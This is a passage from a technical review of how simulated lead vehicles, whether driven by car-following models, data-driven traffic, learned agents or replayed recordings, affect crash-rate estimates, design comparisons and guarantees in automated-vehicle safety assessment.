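### What the recent calibration results add

The latest work focuses on estimating the randomness correctly. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) fits the IDM to individual drivers, with either independent or persistent noise. According to the paper, leaving out unexplained variation in people's driving makes later simulations look more certain than they are.

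In their 2026 work on scoring rules, Zhou and colleagues tested how much data such estimates need by simulating drivers with a known amount of acceleration noise and then trying to estimate it. With the energy score, the typical estimate of the noise's variance was 0.38 from a single drive and 0.45 from 12 drives, compared with a true value of 0.47. The single-drive estimate makes the standard deviation about 10% too small, and an error of that size changed the crash rate elevenfold in the calculation above.

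A version of the IDM in which the desired headway varies at random was harder to estimate. The true range was 0.60 to 1.33 seconds. Across four scoring methods, the estimated middle of the range was between 0.95 and 0.98 seconds, close to the true 0.97, but the estimated lower end varied from 0.55 to 0.82 seconds. The lower end matters more for safety because it describes the lead drivers who follow most closely.

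Some researchers estimate uncertainty by cutting one long drive into overlapping pieces and fitting the model to each. Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% of the time, while intervals from 12 separate drives contained it 96% of the time. A crash-rate estimate based on a single recording per driver is therefore likely to look more precise than it is.

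### Estimating the tail from hard braking alone

Extreme value methods ignore ordinary driving and fit a curve only to values above a high threshold. For braking harder than 3 m/s², the usual choice is a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that such braking also exceeds x is then

(1 + k(x − 3) / s)^(−1/k)

The scale s describes how far braking typically goes beyond the threshold, and k describes the shape of the tail. A positive k means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative k means that braking has a maximum.

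Huang and colleagues found that such methods help somewhat but can add their own bias, because real tails don't follow the assumed curve exactly. They also found that an estimate of the tail's shape is a good indicator of when the data are too sparse to trust.

Laughter's data contain only about 24 episodes above 3 m/s², so the uncertainty is large. If the episodes are independent and the true k is near zero, the standard error of k is about 0.2. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the share of hard-braking episodes that exceed 6 m/s², if s is 0.7 m/s².

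| Tail shape k | Share that exceed 6 m/s² |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 73 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 22 |

These values of k are only one standard error either side of zero, yet the resulting estimates differ by a factor of more than 700. Tyre grip limits braking, so k should eventually turn negative, but the maximum braking may be well above 6 m/s².

Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 400 episodes, or roughly 490 hours of following if hard braking is as common as in Laughter's recordings. Zhao and colleagues already had at least 2,268 hours, since each of their 163,332 stretches lasted over 50 seconds. With less smoothing, and a check of the video to rule out sensor errors, the same recordings could show how often lead vehicles brake at 6 m/s². Their equation predicts that this would practically never happen in that time, so even one confirmed case would be strong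 evidence against the normal tail.

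## Lead vehicles inside simulated traffic, and models that avoid every crash

An assessor who doesn't know how often real drivers brake hard can try to estimate this from simulated traffic, in which a model controls every vehicle except the automated one. The lead vehicle then brakes because the vehicle ahead has slowed, not because someone scripted it to. The slowing passes from vehicle to vehicle, starting from a cause such as a red light, a merging lorry or the end of a queue.

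Placing the lead vehicle inside simulated traffic has two advantages over driving it with a script or random noise. Short gaps and hard braking can occur together, as they do in real dense traffic, without the assessor estimating how they are linked. The automated vehicle can also influence the traffic ahead of its lead vehicle. The drawback is that the lead vehicle's braking depends on every model between it and the original event.

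Suppose the lead vehicle approaches a stationary queue at 25 m/s. An IDM driver with the typical values used earlier starts to brake about 270 metres away, if the simulator's detection range extends that far, and never brakes harder than about 2.1 m/s². A driver distracted by a phone who starts braking 60 metres away has to brake at 5.2 m/s². An automated vehicle 30 metres behind the distracted driver, with a one-second delay, has to brake at 4.8 m/s², while gentle braking is enough behind the IDM driver. Neither lead driver crashes, so counting crashes among the simulated drivers would miss this difference.

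### Drivers who never make a mistake

A driver usually brakes late and hard because of a mistake, such as looking away, misjudging the closing speed or following too closely. In the standard models, the simulated driver knows the gap and both speeds exactly at every time step and, with typical parameters, keeps a comfortable gap.

Laughter's 2026 study of risky following, described earlier, shows how much a model's parameters can affect how often it crashes. To test a risk measure, Laughter simulated an IDM driver behind a leader that braked on command. A pilot version with the default parameters produced no collisions, which Laughter attributes to the large gaps those parameters set. Laughter then varied the parameters from timid to aggressive, allowing gaps as short as those in the recordings, and ran 4,200 braking events. The follower hit the leader in 30.2% of them.

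That percentage shows that the IDM's crash avoidance depends on its parameters as well as its equation. When the IDM controls the lead vehicle, the same parameters largely determine whether the automated vehicle behind ever has to deal with late braking. The percentage is not a crash rate for any real road, because Laughter did not fit the range of drivers to data.

Fitting the parameters to ordinary driving does not necessarily solve the problem. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, fitted the IDM to recordings from Michigan and used it for the motorway traffic around a simulated automated vehicle, which was itself an IDM driver with a rule for changing lanes. The automated vehicle did not crash once in about 1.2 million miles. In traffic that they built directly from recorded behaviour,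 it crashed 276 times over the same distance. An assessor who had tested it only in IDM traffic would have concluded that it was extremely safe.

Near misses are also scarce in simulated traffic that uses a default driver model. In *An Assessment of Safety-Based Driver Behavior Modeling in Microscopic Simulation*, Abdelhalim and Abbas (2022) simulated an hour of traffic in Vissim, using the traffic volumes, speeds and signal timings of a real intersection. They tested the default Wiedemann model and a modified optimal-velocity model. In the modified model, the driver's preferred speed depends on time to collision instead of the gap, and part of the acceleration is based on footage of drivers at the site. The modified model controls a vehicle only while it is moving at 5 m/s or more behind a slower one.

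With the default model, 31 of the 2,667 vehicles (1.2%) had a time to collision of one second or less at some point while following, compared with 210 (7.9%) with the modified model. Most of the default model's low values occurred as vehicles pulled up at the stop lines. The modified model also produced low values past the lines, where vehicles accelerate away and lanes merge.

Both numbers come from models, so the comparison doesn't show that 210 is closer to what happens at the real intersection. A vehicle also counts even if its time to collision falls below the limit for only one 0.1-second step. Even so, changing the driver model on the same road, with the same traffic and signals, made critical following nearly seven times as common. An automated vehicle placed in the default traffic would meet far fewer lead vehicles that braked late.

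### Letting simulated drivers look away

One remedy is to build mistakes into the model. Yan and colleagues describe earlier work by Yang and colleagues that gives drivers random reaction delays and periods of distraction, with lengths based on real data. A simple model might hold the vehicle's speed constant while the driver is distracted, then brake as hard as necessary once the driver looks up.

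In the following example, the front car brakes from 25 m/s to a standstill at 6 m/s². The lead vehicle is 48 metres behind it, the IDM's steady gap in the earlier worked case. The automated vehicle is another 30 metres back and responds one second after the lead vehicle starts braking.

| Lead driver looks away for | Lead vehicle must brake at | Automated vehicle must brake at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.1 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
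| 1 s | 4.2 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| 2 s | 6.2 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| 3 s | 12.4 m/s², so it crashes | 10.4 m/s², if the crash stops the lead vehicle dead |

A comfortable following distance therefore doesn't protect the automated vehicle from a distracted lead driver. In the last row, the lead vehicle hits the front car at about 15 m/s even if it brakes at 8 m/s². The two cars would probably slide forward, giving the automated vehicle somewhat more room than the table assumes. But a lead vehicle that crashes can stop more abruptly than braking allows, and simulated traffic that never crashes omits this hazard.

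The assessor also has to decide how often such lapses happen. If 2% of lead drivers miss the first two seconds of the front car's hard braking, one hard stop in 50 will produce the result in the third row of the table or a worse one. Real drivers probably choose quieter moments to look away, so a model that distracts them at random may produce too many late stops. Without good data on when people look away, adding distraction could make overly careful traffic too careless.

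### Do simulated conflicts track real ones?

Traffic engineers, who use simulations to compare the safety of road designs, have argued about a similar problem for years. Since simulated vehicles rarely crash, engineers count conflicts, which are encounters that would end in a collision if nobody changed speed or direction. If simulated conflicts corresponded closely to real ones, an assessor would have some reason to trust the braking that produces them.

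*Calibrating Driver Aggression Parameters in Microscopic Simulation Using Safety-Surrogate Measures* (Hong and Abbas, 2025) reviews the dispute. Critics have pointed out that Vissim's default settings need extensive calibration and that its drivers can't break traffic laws as real ones do. Other researchers have found that calibration makes the simulated conflicts more realistic, but that only some of the fitted parameters work at another intersection.

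Hong and Abbas then put the IDM into a Vissim model of a five-mile loop of roads in Blacksburg, Virginia. They ran 84 combinations of 11 inputs and used the results to find values that reproduced the real conflict counts. They conclude that the method can match those counts closely. However, with 11 inputs to adjust and only three kinds of conflict to match (crossing, rear-end and lane-change), quite different simulated drivers could produce the same totals. For example, short gaps with prompt braking could produce as many rear-end conflicts as long gaps with late braking.

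Some studies compare the simulated conflicts with crash records instead. NRSO's *Validating traffic simulation for crash risk assessment using field crash data* (2025), from a Greek road-safety observatory, summarises one by Maria Oikonomou and George Yannis. They converted conflicts from the simulator Aimsun into levels of crash risk and compared them with crashes recorded from 2017 to 2019. The roads fell into a low-risk and a high-risk group, and the method predicted crash risk with about 87.7% accuracy. This is useful for deciding which roads need attention, but it is weak evidence about braking, because traffic volumes and road layouts could be enough to identify the dangerous roads even if the simulated drivers braked unrealistically.

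A more demanding test is to predict the number of crashes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) does this for five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds. The study simulated the morning peak hour five times at each intersection, using the Wiedemann model and a learned model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. It then fitted a generalised Pareto curve to the lowest times to collision and extended the curve to zero, the point at which a crash occurs.

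The Wiedemann vehicles never crashed, and their conflicts gave predictions that were either zero or statistically invalid. The IDM gave much the same result. These tests used the simulator's default parameters, whereas earlier researchers had obtained useful predictions after fitting the Wiedemann model to the intersections they studied. The Leeds result is therefore mainly a warning against using default driver parameters for safety work.

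The crash rates predicted from the learned model's conflicts fell within the 95% confidence intervals around the recorded rates at all five intersections. When the researchers pooled the five runs before fitting the curve, only three predictions fell within the intervals. The intervals are very wide because the five intersections had only 17 crashes in total over three years. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have fallen within all five. The model did better than that guess in one respect, by predicting the highest rate for the intersection with the most crashes.

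The calculation also treats every hour of the year, including those at night, as a peak hour. This should make the predictions too high if everything else is correct, so some of the agreement may come from errors that cancel out.

The learned model's crashes were much less realistic than its near misses. It produced no crashes at three intersections. At the other two, its simulated crash rates were equivalent to 1,752 and 47,304 a year, compared with recorded averages of 0.67 and 2.67. The higher figure is extrapolated from about 27 crashes in five simulated hours. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few crashes for the model to learn how they happen. An automated vehicle in this traffic could encounter a lead vehicle that behaves realistically and then does something no driver would.

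### Traffic built from recorded behaviour

Yan and colleagues recorded 276 crashes in simulated motorway traffic that uses no car-following equation in most situations. They sorted about 8,200 hours of Michigan driving by the driver's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed, and recorded how often drivers chose each acceleration in each situation. The simulation draws each driver's acceleration at random from the frequencies for the current situation. Similar tables give the probability of changing lanes. The simulation uses the IDM in situations missing from the data.

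Small errors in the tables add up over a long run, so the simulated speeds at first drifted far from the real ones. The researchers adjusted the tables just enough to make the long-run distribution match the recordings. They measured the remaining mismatch on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

| Simulated traffic | Mismatch in speeds | Mismatch in gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted IDM | 0.76 | 0.66 |
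| Fitted Wiedemann 99 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Recorded behaviour, before adjustment | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Recorded behaviour, after adjustment | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The vehicles in the two standard models kept to a narrow range of speeds and gaps, so they lacked the variety of real drivers. The data-driven traffic is clearly better in this respect, but it has three serious limitations for hard braking.

- No vehicle can brake harder than 4 m/s².
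- Speeds always stay between 20 and 40 m/s, so a lead vehicle travelling at 25 m/s can slow by only 5 m/s and never stops.
- The tables don't take the driver's previous acceleration into account, so hard braking lasts only if the driver happens to draw similar values several times in a row.

So none of the 276 crashes can have followed an emergency stop by the lead vehicle. They show that more varied traffic can expose an automated vehicle's weaknesses, but not how well the vehicle would cope with a lead vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s².

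The Michigan group later simulated city streets at the Mcity test facility. Liu and colleagues first checked the simulated traffic without an automated vehicle. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to that in Ann Arbor's records.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator behind these figures. The simulator adds dangerous behaviour to ordinary traffic as separate events, each with a condition that makes it possible, an action and a probability. For example, when a driver is within 20 metres of a vehicle that is at least 5 m/s slower, an event can make the driver run into that vehicle. The designers can adjust the probabilities so that the overall crash rate matches real records, in which case a close match mainly shows that the adjustment worked.

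### Why a correct crash rate can hide the wrong braking

Even an independent match would not validate the lead vehicles, because the rate of rear-end crashes depends both on how lead vehicles slow and on whether followers respond in time. A simulation with too little hard braking and too many inattentive followers can still produce the right crash rate.

Suppose real lead vehicles brake hard 1,000 times per million miles, and human followers hit them once in every 1,000 cases, or once per million miles. A simulation with only 100 hard brakings per million miles, but followers who crash in one of every 100 cases, has the same crash rate. If an automated vehicle that crashes once in every 500 cases replaces the follower, it would have two crashes per million miles on the real road, twice as many as the humans. In the simulation it would have 0.2, and look five times as safe as they are.

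Matching the share of rear-end crashes doesn't help, because both versions of the traffic have the same number. The assessor would need to check the lead vehicles separately by comparing how often they brake hard, from what speeds and with what gap behind them. The comparison at Mcity covers crashes by type and location. Liu and colleagues also show the simulated traffic's density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but say they had no real data for comparison.

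The rear-end event that Sun and colleagues describe makes a follower fail to brake, which is a sensible way to generate rear-end crashes between human drivers. A lead vehicle that failed to brake would crash into the car in front of it, as in the last row of the distraction table. The event would not produce the more common case of a driver who notices late, brakes very hard and just manages to stop.

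### One crash every 330 miles

The Michigan researchers used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, the open-source driving system that had followed so far behind its lead vehicle in the scripted test. It drove about 3,500 laps of a route with junctions and roundabouts, and a lap ended early if its vehicle crashed. To save time, the researchers used importance sampling to make dangerous moves by surrounding drivers more common. They call the result a naturalistic and adversarial environment. Sun and colleagues report that the method speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

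The estimate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or about one every 330 miles. Ordinary simulation would also have been practical for a vehicle this unsafe, because about 14,000 miles would give an estimate within 20% at 80% confidence, the precision that Zhao and colleagues used. The same precision would take about 14 million miles for a vehicle as safe as a human driver, so accelerating the simulation matters much more for a system that is nearly ready for the road.

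The estimate is again only as realistic as the simulated drivers, but the fine details of their behavior hardly matter here because Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often as humans. An earlier test by Sun and colleagues found 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The ratios differ partly because the earlier paper used a human benchmark of 1.86 crashes per million miles and the later one used 3.00.

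The result is much weaker evidence of how Autoware copes with a braking lead vehicle. Autoware's crashes included head-on, angle and sideswipe collisions, and the faults that Liu and colleagues examined in detail involved roundabouts, right of way and traffic lights. In some rear-end crashes, Autoware may have been the vehicle hit from behind. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a vehicle cut in, Autoware braked to a complete stop, and then moved off so slowly that the driver behind ran into it. That crash reveals a weakness in Autoware, but Autoware had avoided its lead vehicle.

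### Learned traffic on the benchmarks

Learned traffic agents replace both the equation and the table with a neural network trained on recordings. The version of SMART in *Driving is a Game* (2025), for example, chooses each vehicle's next movement from a set of 1,024 short motions. Because the network takes the surrounding road and vehicles as input, it can learn to change lanes, give way or squeeze past an obstacle, as well as follow the vehicle ahead.

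The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge compares such models by how closely their simulated traffic resembles recordings. Sun and colleagues report that SMART achieved state-of-the-art results on it. Hickert and colleagues say the scenarios last only 9 to 20 seconds, so they contain very few emergencies. In the American car-following recordings discussed earlier, drivers braked harder than 3 m/s² about 24 times in 29 hours. At that rate, about one eight-second clip in 540 would contain such braking. A model could therefore simulate all of these events wrongly with little effect on its average score.

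The nuPlan benchmark allows a more direct comparison with the IDM. Its IDM vehicles start with their recorded positions and speeds and then follow the centre of the lane (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). *nuPlan-R* compared these vehicles with its own learned agents in eight-second simulations, using the same driving software for the automated vehicle in both cases.

| | Replayed recordings | IDM | Learned agents |
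|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in times to collision (0 is identical) | n/a | 0.062 | 0.015 |
| Collisions involving the automated vehicle | 1.53% | 2.33% | 1.45% |
| Collisions between other vehicles | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.44% |

The first row is the most relevant to a lead vehicle. The IDM's times to collision were too long, which fits the other evidence that it is too cautious. The learned agents' times were much closer to those in the recordings. But this measure covers all the traffic and depends mostly on common, harmless situations.

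The collision rates are harder to interpret. IDM vehicles rarely hit each other, but they collided with the automated vehicle more often than the learned agents did. *nuPlan-R* explains that IDM vehicles respond only to the vehicle ahead in their lane, so at a junction they can drive into the automated vehicle's path. Even the replayed recordings contain collisions between other vehicles, presumably because of small errors in the recorded positions, so a rate of 0.44% doesn't mean that the learned agents crash realistically.

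nuPlan's main score rates the automated vehicle's driving and combines collisions, time to collision, comfort and progress. On the benchmark's harder scenarios, changing the traffic changed which software came out ahead. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner mentioned earlier, scored 75.2 in IDM traffic and 67.3 among learned agents. PlanTF, which learned to drive by imitating people, rose from 60.3 to 73.4. A developer choosing between them would therefore pick a different one depending on the traffic model.

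*nuPlan-R* treats the change as evidence that simplified traffic inflates the scores of rule-based planners. Alternatively, imitation planners may do well among learned agents because both copy the same kind of human driving. *CaRL* (2025) found something similar when comparing IDM traffic with replayed recordings. Imitation planners scored 85 to 90 in replayed traffic, which they had trained on, but had difficulty adapting to IDM traffic. PDM-Closed scored above 92 in both. Neither comparison isolates the lead vehicle, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from its braking.

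The lead vehicle in *nuPlan-R* may not be a learned agent. To save computing time, the benchmark uses the neural network to control only the vehicles that seem to interact most with the automated vehicle, and replays the rest. Vehicles score higher in this selection if they are close to the automated vehicle, travelling at a different speed or heading in a different direction. A lead vehicle in steady following scores well only for being close, so the benchmark may replay it at a busy junction.

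### Replaying recorded leaders

Replay is often a good choice for a lead vehicle because it reproduces real braking without requiring a model of reaction times, distraction or pedal use. If a driver looked away and then braked at 7 m/s², the recording includes the braking, even though nobody knows the driver looked away. All the vehicles ahead can follow their recorded paths too, so the lead vehicle's braking still fits the traffic it was responding to.

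Replay can't reproduce events that the recordings lack. If 1,000 recorded hours of car-following contain no emergency stops, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence.

Recordings can also end too early. An instrumented car usually records a lead vehicle only while following it. If the human driver changed lanes to avoid a braking lead vehicle, the recording of that vehicle as a leader ends at the lane change, although an automated vehicle that stayed in the lane would have had to deal with the rest of the braking. Drones and roadside cameras avoid this problem within the stretch of road they cover.

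Replayed vehicles in neighbouring lanes can't respond when the automated vehicle drives somewhere the recorded car didn't. If it follows 40 metres further back, a driver who originally moved into the lane behind the recorded car may now cut in front of the automated vehicle, at a distance no driver chose, or drive into its side. The assessor can reduce this problem by replaying only the lead vehicle and the traffic ahead of it, and using reactive models for all other vehicles. The lead vehicle then brakes exactly as a real driver did, and the vehicles behind and alongside can respond to the automated vehicle's position.

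## How accurate the lead vehicle must be for each kind of conclusion

How closely a simulated lead vehicle must match real ones depends on what the assessor wants to conclude. It is accurate enough if replacing it with real lead vehicles would not change the conclusion. The dummy car in Euro NCAP's braking test is sufficient for that test even though it behaves like few real drivers. Replaying a recorded driver produces very realistic braking, but a thousand uneventful hours of such recordings are not enough to estimate a crash rate.

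### The crash rate as a sum

Suppose an assessor sorts everything that lead vehicles do into kinds of motion, m, each defined by the speed, the braking and the gap behind. Let f(m) be how often the automated vehicle meets that kind of motion per million kilometres, and p(m) the chance that it then hits the lead vehicle. The rate of such crashes is

crash rate = Σ f(m) · p(m)

A simulation replaces the real frequencies f with the model's frequencies, f̂. If the simulated automated vehicle behaves like the real one, the resulting error is

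error in crash rate = Σ [ f̂(m) − f(m) ] · p(m)

Even a large error in the model's frequencies has no effect on the crash rate where p is zero, but any error changes the rate by almost its full amount where p is close to one.

For example, both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s when the lead vehicle brakes to a standstill at a constant rate. The automated vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay. It avoids contact if the gap at the start is at least this long:

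| Lead vehicle brakes at | Gap needed with a 0.5 s delay | Gap needed with a 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 1.5 m | 13.5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 12.5 m | 37.5 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25.5 m | 50.5 m |

If the slower system follows at 37.5 metres, it crashes only when the lead vehicle brakes harder than 6 m/s². The next table gives invented frequencies per million kilometres for such stops, along with the frequencies from two models.

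| Lead vehicle brakes at | Real frequency | Model 1 | Model 2 | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4 m/s² | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 m/s² | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| over 6 m/s² | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Crashes** | **2** | **0.2** | **2** | |

Model 1 gets more than 99% of the stops right but underestimates the crash rate tenfold. Model 2 produces twice as many ordinary stops as it should but gets the crash rate exactly right. Model 1 would score better on almost any general measure of fit.

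How hard the lead vehicle must brake to cause a crash also depends on the automated vehicle. At a 25-metre gap, the slower system crashes when the lead vehicle brakes harder than about 4.8 m/s², and the quicker one only above 7.9 m/s². As a system improves, its remaining failures occur in rarer events, for which there are fewer recordings. A rough lead-vehicle model can be enough to identify a system that crashes every few hundred miles, but useless for assessing one that is nearly as safe as a human driver.

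For real driving software, p is rarely exactly zero, because a sensor can miss a vehicle that is doing nothing unusual. If the software missed the lead vehicle in one of every 10,000 gentle stops, the 1,000 gentle stops in the table would add 0.1 crashes per million kilometres. Model 2 would double that part of the crash rate, but gentle stops are common enough to count accurately.

### Duration, onset and what came before

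A model can have the right number of hard brakings and still give the wrong crash rate, because crashes also depend on how long the braking lasts. If the slower system is again following at 37.5 metres and the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² to a standstill, the system needs a gap of 50.5 metres and crashes. If the lead vehicle instead eases off after one second and continues at 17 m/s, the system needs only about 13 metres. A crash becomes unavoidable only once the braking has lasted roughly 2.5 seconds and slowed the lead vehicle to about 5 m/s.

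Random-acceleration models also have difficulty producing long, hard stops. In Zhao and colleagues' equation, braking typically fades by half in 1.3 seconds, so giving the noise a heavier tail would add brief moments of hard braking but still too few long, hard stops.

How quickly the braking builds up matters almost as much. If the lead vehicle takes one second to reach 8 m/s², the slower system needs 38.4 metres instead of 50.5, nearly the same as if the lead vehicle braked at 6 m/s² instantly. This assumes that the delay still starts when the lead vehicle begins to brake. If the software did not detect such a gradual start, the distance would shrink by less.

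The lead vehicle's motion before it brakes also matters. If it has been pulling away, the automated vehicle might be accelerating at 1 m/s² when the braking starts, and keep accelerating during its 1.5-second delay. It would then need 45 metres to cope with braking at 6 m/s², compared with 37.5 metres if it had been holding its speed. This difference cannot appear in tests whose script always starts from a steady speed.

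### What has to be right for each conclusion

The four conclusions described at the start place different demands on these features.

| | Specified test | Comparison of designs | Crash rate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak braking | as specified | realistic where the designs' results differ | correct frequency wherever the vehicle can crash | the hardest allowed |
| Duration and onset | as specified | same | same | every allowed profile |
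| Preceding acceleration | as specified | same | same | every allowed history |
| Starting headway | as specified | the one each design would keep | the vehicle's own, plus cut-ins | the shortest allowed |
| Dependence between them | irrelevant | matters if the designs fail in different situations | must be correct | irrelevant if the search covers every combination |

In a specified test, the simulated lead vehicle has to match the specification. Whether real drivers behave that way affects only whether the test is worth running. Even a small departure can change the result. If the specification calls for braking at 6 m/s² and the simulated vehicle brakes at 5.7 m/s², the slower system needs 34.8 metres instead of 37.5, so at a following distance of 36 metres it would pass a test it should have failed.

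A crash rate requires the most accurate lead vehicle, because events such as hard braking must occur as often in the simulation as in real traffic, and in the same combinations. Dense traffic produces short gaps and hard braking together, so a simulation that treats them as independent misses crashes.

The starting headway also depends on the automated vehicle, which sets its own distance in steady following, so a simulation has to run long enough for the software to settle. Olleja gives the example of adding adaptive cruise control to recordings of real crashes. These recordings typically cover only the last five seconds, which may be too short for the system to reach its normal speed and distance. A car that had been using the system all along would have slowed earlier and might never have reached the dangerous situation.

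A guarantee depends on what lead vehicles can do, not how often they do it. Unrealistic motions within the assumed limits cannot make a false guarantee look true; their only effect is to produce counterexamples that will not occur on the road. A false guarantee can look true if real drivers exceed the limits or if the search leaves out a permitted motion, such as accelerating before braking.

To turn the guarantee into a statement about risk, the assessor needs to know how often lead vehicles brake harder than the guarantee covers. Suppose it covers braking at up to 7.9 m/s². If lead vehicles exceed that limit once per 10 million kilometres, and the software always responds as promised, the automated vehicle will hit a braking lead vehicle at most once in that distance. The assessor can therefore set an upper limit on the crash rate without modelling ordinary braking.

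### When errors cancel in a comparison

Developers often defend a simplified simulation by saying that they use it only to compare designs, and that any error should affect both designs equally because they face the same lead vehicles. For the two systems above, which differ only in their delay, this is a good argument for trusting the ranking. Starting from the same gap, the slower system hits every lead vehicle that the quicker one hits, so the quicker system is at least as safe under any assumption about how lead vehicles brake.

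The size of the difference is less certain. At a 25-metre gap, the slower system's crash rate depends on how often lead vehicles brake harder than 4.8 m/s², and the quicker system's depends on how often they brake harder than 7.9 m/s². The slower system crashes about 80 times as often as the quicker one with the exponential tail used earlier for hard braking (k = 0, s = 0.7 m/s²), but only about 10 times as often with the heavier tail (k = 0.2). If the quicker system costs more, whether it is worth buying could depend on which ratio is right.

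The ranking of two designs can reverse when they fail in different situations. Suppose design A reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², while design B reacts after 0.5 seconds but brakes at no more than 4 m/s². All vehicles start at 25 m/s.

| Situation | Gap available | A needs | B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stops at 7 m/s² | 37.5 m | 31.9 m | 46.0 m, so it crashes |
| Vehicle cuts in, then slows to 15 m/s at 4 m/s² | 7 m | 8.8 m, so it crashes | 5.0 m |

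If there are really ten emergency stops and four such cut-ins per 10 million kilometres, A has four crashes and B has ten. In a simulation that produces the right number of cut-ins but only a tenth of the emergency stops, A still has four crashes but B has one. The developer would choose B because it appears to crash a quarter as often as A, although it actually crashes two and a half times as often.

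The missing crashes are also the more serious ones. B hits the stopped lead vehicle at about 8 m/s, while A hits the vehicle that cut in at a closing speed of about 4 m/s. Testing both designs behind identical lead vehicles did not prevent the mistake, because almost all of the simulation error was in B's results.

Benchmark rankings can reverse in a similar way, as those of PDM-Closed and PlanTF did in *nuPlan-R*. Another learned planner, Diffusion-Planner, scored higher than the replayed human driver in IDM traffic (83.2 to 75.9) but lower among learned agents (88.5 to 94.3). The human probably scored low in IDM traffic because the replayed driver had been responding to real vehicles, which the IDM then moved elsewhere, and not because of poor driving.

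In *CaRL*, switching from replayed to IDM traffic widened the gap between two planners without changing their order. With replayed traffic, the paper's own planner scored 91.3 and Diffusion-Planner about 90. With IDM traffic, they scored 90.6 and 83, so the gap grew from about one point to almost eight. Neither benchmark isolates the lead vehicle, but both results are evidence against assuming that traffic-model errors generally cancel.

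### What happens when researchers change the data

The most direct evidence on how the choice of lead vehicles affects a safety estimate concerns automatic emergency braking in human-driven cars. In a 2022 study included in the doctoral thesis, Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe asked whether crashes generated from ordinary driving could replace real crashes in estimates of how many crashes the system prevents.

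The data came from three sources. The first was highD, which contains drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. The second was a set of near-crashes from the American everyday-driving study that Wu and colleagues also used. The third was GIDAS, a German database of real crashes that investigators have reconstructed in detail.

Highway traffic and near-crashes contain no impacts, so the researchers had to create them. They selected events in which the lead vehicle braked harder than 2 m/s² and replaced the following driver's evasive braking with no response at all. The lead vehicle kept its recorded motion. They then added two versions of emergency braking to the following vehicle in all three sets and counted the crashes each avoided. The first version was based only on braking, while the second also took into account whether the driver could still steer away comfortably,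 to reduce false alarms.

Both versions avoided a larger share of the artificial crashes than of the real ones. The share was highest in the crashes made from highD, where the lead vehicles braked most gently and an unresponsive driver took longest to reach them. The near-crashes left about as little time as the real crashes, but their impacts were less severe. The real crashes had much larger speed differences, and the lead vehicles that braked did so harder. An assessor who relied on the artificial crashes would therefore have overestimated the braking system's benefit.

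The unresponsive driver strengthens this result, because the artificial crashes were too mild even though nothing a follower does, short of accelerating, could make the impact worse. A more realistic follower would widen the difference. Olleja cites later work by Bärgman and colleagues in which crashes generated from a fuller model of why drivers fail to respond, including glances away from the road, had about half the average change in speed of crashes with unresponsive drivers. Changing only the follower's behaviour can therefore roughly halve a common measure of severity, even with the same source of lead vehicles.

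More than half of the GIDAS lead vehicles were stationary or travelling at a steady, lower speed when the following driver caught up with them. The study's method could not create such crashes because it kept only lead vehicles that braked, so some of the mismatch comes from this selection rule rather than from everyday driving. But Olleja points out that drone footage of dense traffic would rarely supply severe examples anyway, unless the drone was above the tail of a queue.

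The real crash data are also imperfect. Wu and colleagues warn that detailed crash databases over-represent severe crashes, and that investigators who reconstruct a crash have to make assumptions, such as how each driver braked. The impact speed may be fairly accurate, while the vehicles' motion in the seconds before impact partly reflects the reconstruction software. Those assumptions could explain some of the difference between GIDAS and highD, but they are unlikely to explain the large difference in impact severity.

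Olleja (2024), in *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, concluded that the results should discourage researchers from generating crashes from either everyday-driving or near-crash data. The 2026 thesis is somewhat milder and describes near-crashes as more suitable than highD. It also mentions research that combines ordinary driving data with machine learning and extreme value theory to identify critical events, which might eventually help generate realistic crashes.

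The study generated crashes directly from recordings, so it did not test simulated traffic. Olleja still doubts that driver models based on braking as mild as highD's could produce realistic crashes, and knows of no traffic-simulation study that checked its crashes against real impact severity or injury risk. This doubt is reasonable for models that only reproduce the braking in their data. A model that adds distraction can produce harder braking than the data contains, but its crash rate then depends on how well it represents distraction.

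### What happens when they change the driver model

The same thesis replaces the driver in 38 near-crash cut-ins with each of two reference drivers from Regulation No. 157. One braked on average 0.5 seconds later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases. The other braked 0.7 seconds earlier and never crashed, partly because it responded to small sideways movements that a person would ignore.

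The two models therefore differ by about 1.2 seconds, or 30 metres of gap at 25 m/s. The assessor's choice of model can affect whether a cut-in counts as avoidable, and so whether the automated vehicle has to avoid it. The three crashes make the later model look somewhat worse than it is, because near-crashes exclude every case in which the human driver failed to avoid a crash. A fair comparison would include those cases too.

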